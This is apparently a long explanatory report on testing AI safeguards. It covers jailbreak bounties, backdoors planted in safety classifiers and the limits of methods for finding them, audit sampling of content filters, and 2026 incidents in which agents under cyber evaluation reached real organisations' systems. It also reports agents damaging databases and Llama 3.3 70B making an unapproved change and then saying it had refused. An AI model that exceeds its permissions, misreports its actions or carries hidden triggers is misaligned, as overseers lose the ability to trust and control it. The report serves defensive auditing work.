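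There is a strong case for using hostile testing in the release decision. It found the 128-token fault and the blind spot between the paired classifiers, both of which a fixed set of old attacks could easily have missed. It also tests the whole path from prompt to blocked reply. One successful attack is enough to prove that the system can be broken, even after thousands have failed. For the latest design, one person needed 30 hours to find an attack that got answers to at least six of the eight questions. Anyone who argues that the design is safe to release has to explain why that is enough of an obstacle.

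The case against relying on this testing is that a company can present a lack of findings as evidence of strength, even though it chose the testers, questions, rewards and definition of success. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, objected that the first bounty sought only universal jailbreaks, when an attack that works on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The nine reports that succeeded on more than six of the ten questions support his point. GovAI, a research organisation, says in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. It wants companies to report comparable results for each major way they offer a model, since the safeguards may differ. Anthropic, for example, gives some users access to models without the classifiers' restrictions after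 vetting them.

These objections are good reasons not to approve a release based on hours of testing alone. A developer could instead report the least effort that led to a successful attack, along with the attacker's skill and tools, and include attacks from outside the bounty. After deployment, the developer would also need to report how many people are still trying to break the guard, because six months without a bounty report may mean either that the guard is strong or that skilled testers have stopped looking.

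## Hidden triggers planted in a learned guard

A backdoor is a weakness that someone planted on purpose, unlike the unintended weaknesses that red-teamers looked for in Anthropic's classifiers. Whoever supplied the model or its training data chose a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and the classifier behaves normally except on inputs that contain it.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. Human auditors examine the returns the model flags, and the authority accepts the rest. The model is 90% accurate, but a small change to a fraudulent return, such as abbreviating the address differently, makes the model pass it. Only the supplier can work out the right change, and the supplier sells this service to tax evaders.

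That example is invented, but the effect is possible in a real guard. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that tampering with 1% of the fine-tuning data for Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, caused it to miss up to 96% of unsafe inputs that carried the planted trigger.

### Why random tests miss a trigger

Suppose the trigger is one specific 64-bit pattern. A random pattern would match it about once in 2⁶⁴, or 18 billion billion, tries. The 4,603 failure-free tests that support a claimed failure probability of 0.001 for a reactor's protection system would almost certainly not include it. Even if the claim were true for ordinary inputs, an attacker who knows the trigger could use it every time.

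Even a test input that happens to contain the trigger might not reveal the backdoor. The backdoor makes the guard answer "safe", which is correct if the input is harmless. The test therefore has to combine the trigger with something the guard should block, just as a test of the Therac-25's counter also needed a misplaced collimator. Canaries exposed Shire and Kim's hostile updates because those updates weakened detection of ordinary attacks. But a backdoored guard still catches every canary that lacks the trigger, so those canaries don't reveal the backdoor.

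In language models, the trigger is often a short phrase. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put the number of candidates at about 30,000^*k* for a phrase of *k* tokens. At 1,000 tests per second, trying them all would take:

| Trigger | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 30,000 | 30 seconds |
| Two tokens | 900 million | 10 days |
| Three tokens | 27 trillion | about 860 years |
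| 64 bits | 18 billion billion | about 585 million years |

A learned trigger can be less exact than a bit pattern, which helps the defender. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examines a Llama 2 chat model that complied with harmful requests when they included the phrase "Discussing OpenAI". The full phrase worked in about two thirds of 50 trials. Fragments, some as short as "Dis" or "AI", worked in 36% to 70%.

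### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain backdoors that no efficient test can find. If the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, the proof applies to every kind of model, and the tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. If the tester also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only models that learn from random Fourier features (fixed random wave functions of the input) and random ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Both are simple models, and neither is the kind of language model that companies use as a guard.

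Many backdoors are much easier to find than cryptographic ones. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can train a second model to learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too.

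Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using 10,000 triggered examples. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule was designed to be hard, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The defender also did about as well as the attacker when the trigger was a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern in word choice. So a defender who has examples doesn't need to know what type of trigger to expect.

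The examples are hard to get. Kaneko suggests red teaming and investigations after an incident, but by then the guard has already failed in the case of an incident. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who can edit the weights directly. Other researchers have used that kind of access to build cryptographic backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

### Repairing a model without finding the fault

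A user can sometimes repair a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues described a way to do this in a 2024 paper. Their method calculates the answer to a suspicious input from the model's outputs on random inputs, where a backdoor rarely has any effect, instead of relying on the model's direct answer.

The simplest case is a function for which *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*), so that

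*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

Suppose a model *f* should compute 3*x* for whole numbers from 0 to 99, in arithmetic that drops the hundreds, so 195 becomes 95. The supplier has made it answer 0 instead of 60 when *x* = 20, so it is wrong on 1% of inputs. To get a reliable answer for 20, the user picks a random *r*, say 45, and asks for *f*(20 + 45) and *f*(45). The model answers 95 and 35, and the user subtracts to get the correct answer, 60, without asking about 20.

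Each such calculation counts as one vote. It uses two answers, and each of the two inputs, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. Each has a 1% chance of being the bad one, so a vote is wrong at most 2% of the time. In this example, that happens when *r* is 0 or 20. The user repeats the calculation with a new random *r* each time and takes the majority. Out of three votes, the chance that at least two are wrong is at most

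3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. With five votes, the chance that at least three are wrong falls to about 0.008%.

The method works however well the supplier has hidden the backdoor, because the supplier can choose *x* but not *r*. It requires only that the model be right on most inputs, which the user can check with ordinary random tests. Those tests can show that the backdoor affects few inputs, even though they can't find it.

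The user also has to know that the true function has this form. The method removes genuine exceptions along with planted ones, so if the correct answer for 20 really were 0, the vote would still return 60.

With real-valued inputs in a limited range, *x* + *r* may fall outside the range, and its distribution depends on the *x* that the attacker chose. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a straight line with *x*, so that each point looks like an ordinary random input. They draw a line through the model's answers at those two points and extend it to *x* to estimate the answer there. They repeat this and take the median of the estimates. Small errors in the model's answers grow as the line is extended further. For a function of 1,000 variables, the basic version requires a model that is 20,000 times as accurate on ordinary inputs as the answer the method guarantees.

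Similar methods cover functions close to a polynomial. For inputs made of bits, they also cover "Fourier-heavy" functions, which combine a limited number of strong patterns. These include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. The proofs for all these cases assume that inputs are spread uniformly over the whole range.

A language classifier is not known to meet these conditions. Real prompts are a tiny, uneven part of all possible text strings, and nobody has found a way to combine a suspicious prompt with random ones so that the classifier's answers to the combinations show whether the original is harmful. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that for arbitrary data, a repair that can only query the model in general takes at least as much work as training a new one. They leave open whether repair could take less work for some broader family of functions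 common in real data.

### Searching for the trigger

No guaranteed repair exists for backdoored language classifiers, so many defenders try to reconstruct the trigger. With a guard, they already know that the most dangerous kind of backdoor would let harmful text through. They can therefore add candidate phrases to harmful texts that the guard catches and see whether the verdict changes.

Li and colleagues start from a list of promising single tokens and extend them one token at a time. If a search kept only the best candidate at each step, it would test about 90,000 candidates for a three-token phrase instead of 27 trillion. They report that their method reliably recovers the planted phrases. But this kind of search works only if part of the trigger has some effect, as the fragments did in the Llama 2 model. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes attacks that work only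 when several separate triggers appear together, so the search would detect no effect from any one of them alone.

Kaneko measured how this difficulty grows with the number of strings in the trigger. An existing search tool, PICCOLO, proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's responses served as the labels. With one or two strings, the defender could learn the rule from as few examples as with correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. In these tests, PICCOLO searched for inputs that produced a known sentence, so the defender had the advantage of knowing what the backdoor did.

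Every search also covers only the candidates on its list. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several search methods on text classifiers and finds that its own method performs best, with the widest lead on a three-token trigger. It leaves PICCOLO out of the comparison for the trigger "mb" because PICCOLO's token list does not contain "mb".

A defender who has the model's weights can search them for the trigger instead. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks all 49,152 tokens in a model's vocabulary by how much fine-tuning seems to have changed the model's handling of them, and tests this method against three attackers who tried to move the signal into deeper layers. One version of the method recovered the trigger in eight of 12 cases. Another, which also considered the context around each token, recovered it in all 12. Even if the cases were independent and typical, 12 out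 of 12 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner works without knowing the trigger or the harmful response in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the scanner tries to make a model reproduce training examples it has memorised, looks for recurring pieces of text and ranks them as possible triggers. On a task where the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models. It is designed mainly for fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context.

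The difference matters when the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The approach also needs a model that can write text, so it does not work on a guard that outputs only a score.

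### Inspecting activations

Probes can look for signs that a backdoor is active even when its trigger is unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which linear probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger. This is the most encouraging result for a defender who does not know the trigger type, but it comes from models that researchers backdoored for the experiments. An attacker who knows about the probe could train the backdoor to avoid it.

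A high AUROC may also not be enough when triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contained a trigger, a probe that caught every trigger but wrongly flagged 1% of the other prompts would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger it caught.

Finding where a model recognises a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when the prompt contained a trigger, which the researchers already knew. They broke the activations down into separate features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch in language, but removing certain other features suppressed it.

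### Retraining on clean data

Retraining a suspect model on clean data requires no knowledge of the trigger, but it can fail to remove the backdoor. Clean data contains no triggered inputs, so retraining may do little to change how the model responds to them. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived later safety training. In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors persist through further training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights.

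*BadLLM-TG* (2026) trains a language model to generate likely triggers, then retrains the suspect model on inputs that contain them, with correct labels. This supplies the trigger examples that retraining would otherwise lack, but a trigger that the generator never produces may survive. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activations during training instead of its inputs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this method made backdoors easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger in the models tested.

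Retraining can also serve as a test for hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) finds that adjusting a few of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviour without its usual trigger, even if the examples don't closely resemble that behaviour. The experiments took place in controlled settings, and it is not yet clear how the method compares with other audits.

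### Blind audits of planted behaviour

In a blind audit, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know what was planted, so they can count how often the auditors succeed. They also need to include models with nothing planted, or they can't tell a good auditor from one who always claims to have found something.

An auditor's instructions can affect its score. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses a language model as the auditor. The auditor reads another model's answers to a set of questions and must either describe one hidden behaviour or say there is none. Its prompt instructs it to be decisive even if the evidence is weak, which probably helps it name real behaviours but could also lead it to report hidden behaviours in models that have none.

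The auditor in that study relies mainly on the suspect model's descriptions of itself. *AuditBench* (2026) includes a prompt that creates a harder case by telling a model to display an assigned quirk, deny having it and offer believable alternative explanations. Interviews are even less useful for a guard that can output only "safe" or "unsafe", so its auditors would have to examine its weights, its activations or many of its verdicts.

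The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called TrojAI, which blind-tested automatic detectors of Trojans, another word for backdoors. The aim was to find them before anyone deployed the model. Majurski, Juba and colleagues, who helped organise the programme, explain that teams submitted their detectors as software, which the organisers ran on data the teams had not seen. A public leaderboard showed the results. Keeping the data hidden makes it harder for teams to tune a detector to the test, although repeated submissions can still reveal something about the data.

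The programme also examined "natural" Trojans, trigger-like weaknesses that arise in training without anyone planting them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese et al., 2026) lists their prevalence among its results. Natural Trojans complicate the scoring of detectors, because a detector that finds one in a supposedly clean model may appear to have raised a false alarm. The distinction between planted and natural Trojans matters less to the owner of a guard, since an attacker could use either kind.

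An audit's success rate applies only to the kinds of behaviour that the organisers planted. If auditors find nine out of ten planted phrases, they may still miss most triggers that depend on writing style. Organisers can reduce this problem by varying the type of trigger and keeping the types secret from the auditors, but they can't plant a type that nobody has thought of.

### Controlling data and suppliers

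A buyer can also make a backdoor harder to plant by requiring *verified training*, in which the supplier proves mathematically that it ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) point out that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because control over those alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Verified training helps a buyer who needs only computing power, but is much less useful to one who also relies on the supplier's expertise, because that buyer can't easily judge whether the procedure is sound.

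A company that trains its own guard, starting from a model it trusts, has more control. If outsiders can influence only the labels in its data, Kaneko's result means they can't install a cryptographically protected trigger rule. They may still install a simpler one, so the company needs to record where each training example came from. If it later finds a trigger, it can remove everything from the source that introduced it and retrain from an earlier, unaffected version.

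A second guard from another supplier protects the application even while the trigger is unknown. The same trigger is unlikely to work on both guards unless they share a base model or contaminated data. If the application blocks whatever either guard flags, an attacker has to get past both. The inputs on which the guards disagree may also include triggered examples, which a defender otherwise lacks. But most disagreements will be ordinary mistakes. If the guards disagree on 1% of a million prompts a day, somebody has to decide which of the 10,000 cases to examine.

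## Sampling what a content filter let through

In October 2021, engineers at Facebook noticed that the News Feed was suddenly showing people more misinformation. If an account had repeatedly spread claims that outside fact-checkers rejected, the ranking software was supposed to place its posts lower in the feed, where fewer people would see them. Instead, the software was showing them to more people. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022) describes the fault, based on an internal report that the outlet obtained.

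The fault had been in the software since 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, at least 21 months later. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times, until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022, more than two years after it first entered the software.

Views of posts from repeat offenders rose by as much as 30%. The software also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. According to the internal report, the fault exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks", though this does not mean that half of all views showed harmful posts.

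Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Facebook's parent company Meta, confirmed the fault. He said the company had detected inconsistent demotion on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics. He also said there was no meaningful long-term effect. The fault did not affect posts that qualified for deletion. TechHQ quotes him as saying the report "vastly overstated what this bug was". Both accounts could be right, because a 30% rise in views of a small group of posts may barely change an overall average. Meta has not published figures that would settle the question.

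The engineers noticed the fault from what users were seeing, not from an alarm in the demotion software. A company can look for such failures routinely with an *audit sample*, a set of cases drawn from normal operation and checked by a judge more reliable than the guard. This is difficult because a filter's misses are usually a tiny share of what it passes.

### Counting views instead of posts

Social media companies use audit samples to estimate *prevalence*. Meta defines this as the estimated share of all content views that showed something against its rules. If item *j* received *C*ⱼ views, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the rules and 0 otherwise, then

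prevalence = Σ *C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ / Σ *C*ⱼ

Reviewers draw a random sample of views and label the item seen in each one. An item with a million views is a million times as likely to be sampled as an item with one. Facebook (2019) compared this method to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

More familiar statistics do not measure misses. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech the company removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user reported it, but acknowledged that this rate does not show what the systems miss. If a filter finds 970 posts, users report another 30 and nobody finds the remaining 9,000, the rate is still 97%. A companion statistic that Meta calls precision uses samples of content the company has acted on, so it measures wrongful action.

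User reports are also a poor substitute for sampling. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has estimated the prevalence of policy-violating content daily for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports only a weak correlation between these estimates and confirmed user reports. One reason is that people who look for harmful content do not always report it.

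A low prevalence doesn't prove that a filter works well. If hate speech would account for 10 of every 10,000 views without a filter, one that stops 5% of those views leaves 9.5, a prevalence of only 0.095%. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* describes a dispute of this kind. Documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen included an estimate by Facebook's own researchers that the company acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech. The company answered such claims by pointing to its prevalence figures, which measure the share of views that contain hate speech, not the share of hate speech the company acts on.

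Reviewers can use prevalence to detect a change in exposure if the sample is large enough. Suppose that a kind of harmful post normally receives 0.1% of views and a fault raises this to 0.13%, a 30% increase. In samples of 1,000 views, reviewers would find an average of 1 such post before the change and 1.3 after. For an 80% chance of distinguishing the rise from random variation at the usual 95% confidence level, they would need to label about 200,000 views from each period.

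The reviewers must also label more than rule violations, because Facebook demotes some "borderline" posts that come close to breaking its rules but do not break them. A company needs no reviewers for posts that the software has already marked for demotion. It can compare how many views those posts receive from week to week, and a sudden rise would suggest that the demotion has stopped working.

### A hundred misses in a million items

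Suppose that a filter has passed a million items, 100 of which it should have blocked. An auditor picks 1,000 at random, each item having the same chance. The probability that this uniform sample contains at least one miss is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. The other 90% of the time, the auditor finds nothing. By the formula for failure-free tests, a clean sample of 1,000 is still compatible with nearly 3,000 misses in the million, at 95% confidence. A 95% chance of finding even one of the 100 takes about 30,000 labels, or 500 hours of work if each takes a minute.

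The auditor can find misses faster by sampling where they are more likely. Suppose a warning sign, such as a second model's risk score, flags 1% of the items, and these 10,000 items contain 80 of the 100 misses. A sample of 1,000 from this group yields about eight misses. That gives engineers real examples to study, but no sample from this group can reveal the 20 misses outside it.

To estimate the total, the auditor also needs a sample from everything else:

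| Group | Items | Misses | Items labelled | Misses found, on average | Items each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 8 | 10 |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 990 |

Each miss found then counts for as many items as its label represents:

estimated misses = 10 × (found in suspicious group) + 990 × (found elsewhere)

Without these weights, eight misses among 2,000 labels would give an estimate of 4,000 in the million. With them, the most likely estimate is 80, because the second sample has a 98% chance of containing no misses. If it contains one, the estimate rises to about 1,070. The method is right on average, but any single audit is likely to be somewhat low or far too high. The auditor should also report an upper limit, which is still about 3,000 because finding no misses in 1,000 labels is weak evidence about 990,000 items.

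How to divide the labels depends on their purpose. To collect examples for repairing the filter, the auditor should use nearly all of them on the suspicious group. To estimate the total as precisely as possible, the auditor should use about five sixths of them on the other group, according to the standard formula for such samples, because the few misses there are the main source of uncertainty.

Meta also samples some kinds of views more heavily when the context makes a violation more likely. For very rare violations, it publishes only an upper limit. Pinterest draws each item with a probability roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, rather than sampling from fixed groups. Dobi and colleagues then weight the sampled items to correct for their unequal chances of selection, as importance sampling does for simulated flights. They add a small constant to every score so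 that no item has zero chance of selection. If the risk model gets worse, the estimates remain right on average but become less precise.

### Mistakes by the people who check

Reviewers make mistakes too, and when violations are rare, wrongly labelling harmless items does far more damage than overlooking harmful ones. Let θ be the true share of violations, *r* the share of them that reviewers recognise, and *f* the share of harmless items that they wrongly label as violations. The measured share is

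*m* = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

In the example, θ is 0.0001. If reviewers overlook a tenth of the real misses, the estimate falls by a tenth, to 90. But if they recognise every real miss and wrongly label one harmless item in 1,000, they add about 1,000 false misses to the 100 real ones. The weights make this worse in an individual audit, because a single mistake outside the suspicious group adds 990 to the estimate.

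Auditors who know both error rates can correct the result with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which rearranges the equation above:

θ = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This works only if they know *f* very accurately. If the true value is 0.1% but they believe it is 0.09%, they will calculate about 200 misses instead of 100. Measuring *f* with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 wrong labels, so reviewers would have to label around 100,000 items already known to be harmless.

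Meta may have two people review each item, with a third to break ties. If each reviewer wrongly labels 1% of harmless items and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong on about 0.03%, which is still three times the true miss rate in the example. The mistakes are probably not independent. At Pinterest, experts who check false positives usually find borderline material, and several reviewers could easily misjudge the same item.

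A remedy that takes less work is to have an expert check every item that the first reviewer labelled as a miss. A sample of 1,000 contains only a handful of these. The check removes most false misses, but it cannot find real ones that the first reviewer overlooked.

Language models have made labels much cheaper. In an earlier version of their paper, Dobi and colleagues reported that a language model labelled items at about 5% of the cost of human review and about 100 times the speed. With 20 times as many labels for the same money, a uniform sample from the million items would have an 87% chance of containing a miss, instead of 10%. On test sets labelled by experts, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy. But labellers with similar accuracy can still differ greatly in how often they wrongly flag harmless items, so Pinterest tunes its instructions to the model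 mainly to reduce these errors. The model should also be independent of the filter, because a labeller with the same blind spots will approve the filter's misses.

### Repairing a filter after its traffic changes

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested a way to use labels only when something seems to have changed. They used Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta that classifies a prompt and reply together as "safe" or "unsafe". They added two linear probes that use the classifier's activations to estimate how likely its verdict is to be correct.

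One probe checks "safe" verdicts for missed violations, and the other checks "unsafe" verdicts for harmless content that was blocked. (The "regime" in the title is the verdict.) If the estimated chance that a verdict is correct falls below one half, the system reverses the verdict. In all 60 comparisons, across three classifiers and two datasets, separate probes agreed with the written policy more often than a single shared probe did.

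In one of those tests, the probes caught 35% of the violations that Llama Guard had passed. Probes given only the classifier's confidence score caught 10%. Many of the misses therefore had high confidence scores, and an auditor who checks only low-confidence verdicts will overlook them.

The probes also provide an alarm that needs no labels. The system counts the verdicts that the probes score as doubtful and raises an alarm if the count stays above its normal level. To test this, Sandoval and Topcu introduced a category of material absent from the probes' training, such as fraud or disinformation, and gradually raised its share of traffic from zero to 30%. They did this ten times for each of ten categories. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new material made up 11.5% of traffic. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs in which the mix of traffic stayed the same.

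After an alarm, the repair proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor labels 300 items from the changed traffic and uses them to update the probes. This can change which features the probes look for, whereas re-setting a threshold cannot.
2. The updated system then has to pass a gate, a test on 300 other labelled items that played no part in the update.
3. It passes if the share of violations caught is no more than five percentage points below its level before the change, and the share of harmless items blocked is no more than five points above.
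4. If it fails, the auditor labels another 300 items and tries again, up to four times in all.
5. If the fourth attempt fails, the developer fine-tunes the classifier itself.

A repair therefore requires between 600 and 1,500 labels, including the 300 for the gate. In a separate set of 100 simulated episodes, 79 passed with at most 1,500 labels, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600 and the mean was 870. When Sandoval and Topcu allowed as many labels as their data could supply, 87 episodes passed.

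In 35 of the 79 successes, the updated probes caught no more violations on the gate's items than the old probes did. The old probes had already met that half of the standard, which makes the total of 79 less impressive. The gate is also imprecise. In one episode it contained only 47 violations, so each one changed the share caught by about two percentage points. Across the episodes, the typical error in that share was three to seven points. A system that failed the gate in the 47-violation episode passed on a larger set of 2,820 items.

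Ordinary traffic would also require many more labels. If one item in 1,000 is a violation, collecting 47 violations by random sampling takes about 47,000 labels. Sandoval and Topcu used labels from a language model, which agreed with human labels on 93% of this dataset. A 7% disagreement rate would be far too high for estimating a miss rate of 0.01%. They simulated the changes in traffic and ran the full repair process with only one classifier on one dataset.

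They also tried introducing several categories in succession. Two of the five sequences ended when a new category set off no alarm. Nobody labelled those items, so nobody could tell whether the filter was missing violations. Labelling a small uniform sample every day, whether or not there is an alarm, would help. If the new material made up 30% of traffic and a tenth of it was violations that the filter missed, misses would be 3% of all items, and 100 labelled items would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

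### Faults that appear only in some runs

An audit item usually records how a system responded to a request once. If the system includes a language model, it may respond differently to the same request next time, so one good response does not show that the request is safe.

Khurdi (2026) measured this in *No Task Fails Every Time*, using AI agents that could edit a simulated company's database. After each run, a program compared the database with its earlier state and checked for damage, such as deleted records that were not part of the task. Across 2,128 runs with nine models, no combination of model and task caused damage every time.

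In the main set of results, 13 combinations caused damage at least once. On average, a single run of one of these had an 80% chance of being clean, so one run would catch the problem only 20% of the time. If every combination fails independently in 20% of runs, the chance that ten runs catch it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89%. An average of 20% can hide large differences, however. If half the combinations fail in 5% of runs and half in 35%, ten runs catch only about 69% of them. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage on one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor needs 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage.

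These rates may not apply to ordinary work. Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be fairly frequent but not certain. In a smaller set of five combinations from other models, a single run missed the damage 57.5% of the time. The main set also excludes most rarer faults, because a combination was included only if it caused damage in at least one of eight runs. A task that goes wrong once in 100 runs has only an 8% chance of meeting that condition.

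Auditors who want to find faults with a fixed number of runs should spread them across many tasks rather than repeat a few. Suppose that a tenth of all tasks are faulty and each faulty task fails 20% of the time. Running 100 tasks once each finds two faulty ones on average, while running ten tasks ten times each finds 0.9. Auditors still need to repeat a particular task before they declare it safe.

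Reviewers also need to check what the agent did instead of what it wrote. In one task, the agent needed a review board's approval before making a change. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made an unapproved change and then said it had refused. A reviewer who read only the transcript would have labelled those runs safe.

### Auditing what users actually receive

Even accurate labels can mislead if the auditor samples at the wrong point. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, studied models that choose promising designs in chemistry and machine learning. A developer might check such a model on random candidates and find that it seriously overrates 1% of them. But in use, the model picks the candidate with the highest score, and a candidate may have the highest score *because* the model overrates it. If the model picks from 100 candidates, the chance that its choice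 is overrated can be as high as

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. It can also be close to zero, if the overrated candidates never come out on top. In one experiment, two models trained by the same recipe overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When each picked the best of 1,000, the first never chose an overrated candidate and the second always did.

Ma and Zhao propose auditing the whole workflow. The auditor repeatedly draws a set of candidates, lets the model choose one and checks the choice. If about 300 checks find no bad choices, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of choices are bad. The developer has to repeat the audit after retraining the model or changing the candidates.

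Their study did not involve content filters, but a news feed also selects a few items from many. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts as they come closer to breaking the rules. A feed that favours engagement may therefore promote the posts that a filter was most likely to misjudge. If 100 misses among a million posts each get 50 times the average number of views, they make up 0.01% of the posts but about 0.5% of the views.

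An auditor who samples posts as they leave the filter would miss this effect and any post that bypassed the filter. Sampling views on users' screens covers both, if the sample includes every place users see content. Meta's measurements cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for over 90% of views, but leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. A fault that affected only those conversations would not change the prevalence estimate, however many views Meta sampled.

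## Test environments that were not isolated as believed, 2026

In 2026, several AI companies learned that some of their agents had had internet access during tests that were supposed to be offline. Auditors can find a content filter's misses by sampling its heavy traffic, but they have far fewer cases to check for failed isolation, because an AI agent under test rarely does anything harmful outside the test environment.

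The tests measured how well language models can carry out cyberattacks. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to find a piece of secret text on a fictional target's machines. Developers switch off the filters that would normally block such work, to find out the most the model can do. Network isolation is then the main guard left between the model and other people's computers. The model places a demand on that guard whenever it tries to connect to something outside the network.

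### What Anthropic assumed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during the evaluations. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, had built the environments. Anthropic's prompts described them as simulations with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

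Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and said neither had known about the open connection. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also calls the access unintentional. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

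In their accounts, neither company names anyone whose job was to confirm that the network was closed. Anthropic said that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that it was approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a letter whether anyone had collected the environments' network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. He had asked before, and wrote that Anthropic had not addressed the question in its first reply.

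Anthropic first dated the earliest incident to April. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. If the same misconfiguration caused all four, the exposure lasted nearly six months, or longer if the connection was open before January.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face. This led Anthropic to review its own records, starting on 23 July, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July and informed Irregular on 27 July. By the time Anthropic disclosed the incidents, it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

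### A fault in every run, an incident in very few

Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. These incidents were as rare as the misses in the content-filter example, so reviewers would again need to sample about 30,000 transcripts at random to be reasonably sure of catching one. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs had finished.

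Irregular also argues that existing monitoring tools work poorly on these logs because permitted attacks look much like forbidden ones. Justin Elze, a security executive quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, replied that the company should have solved this problem before selling its tests.

Elze has a point, because finding this fault did not require recognising an attack. If a misconfigured environment had an open connection from the start of each run, a single attempt to reach an outside address before the agent's first step would have revealed it.

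### The model's own restraint

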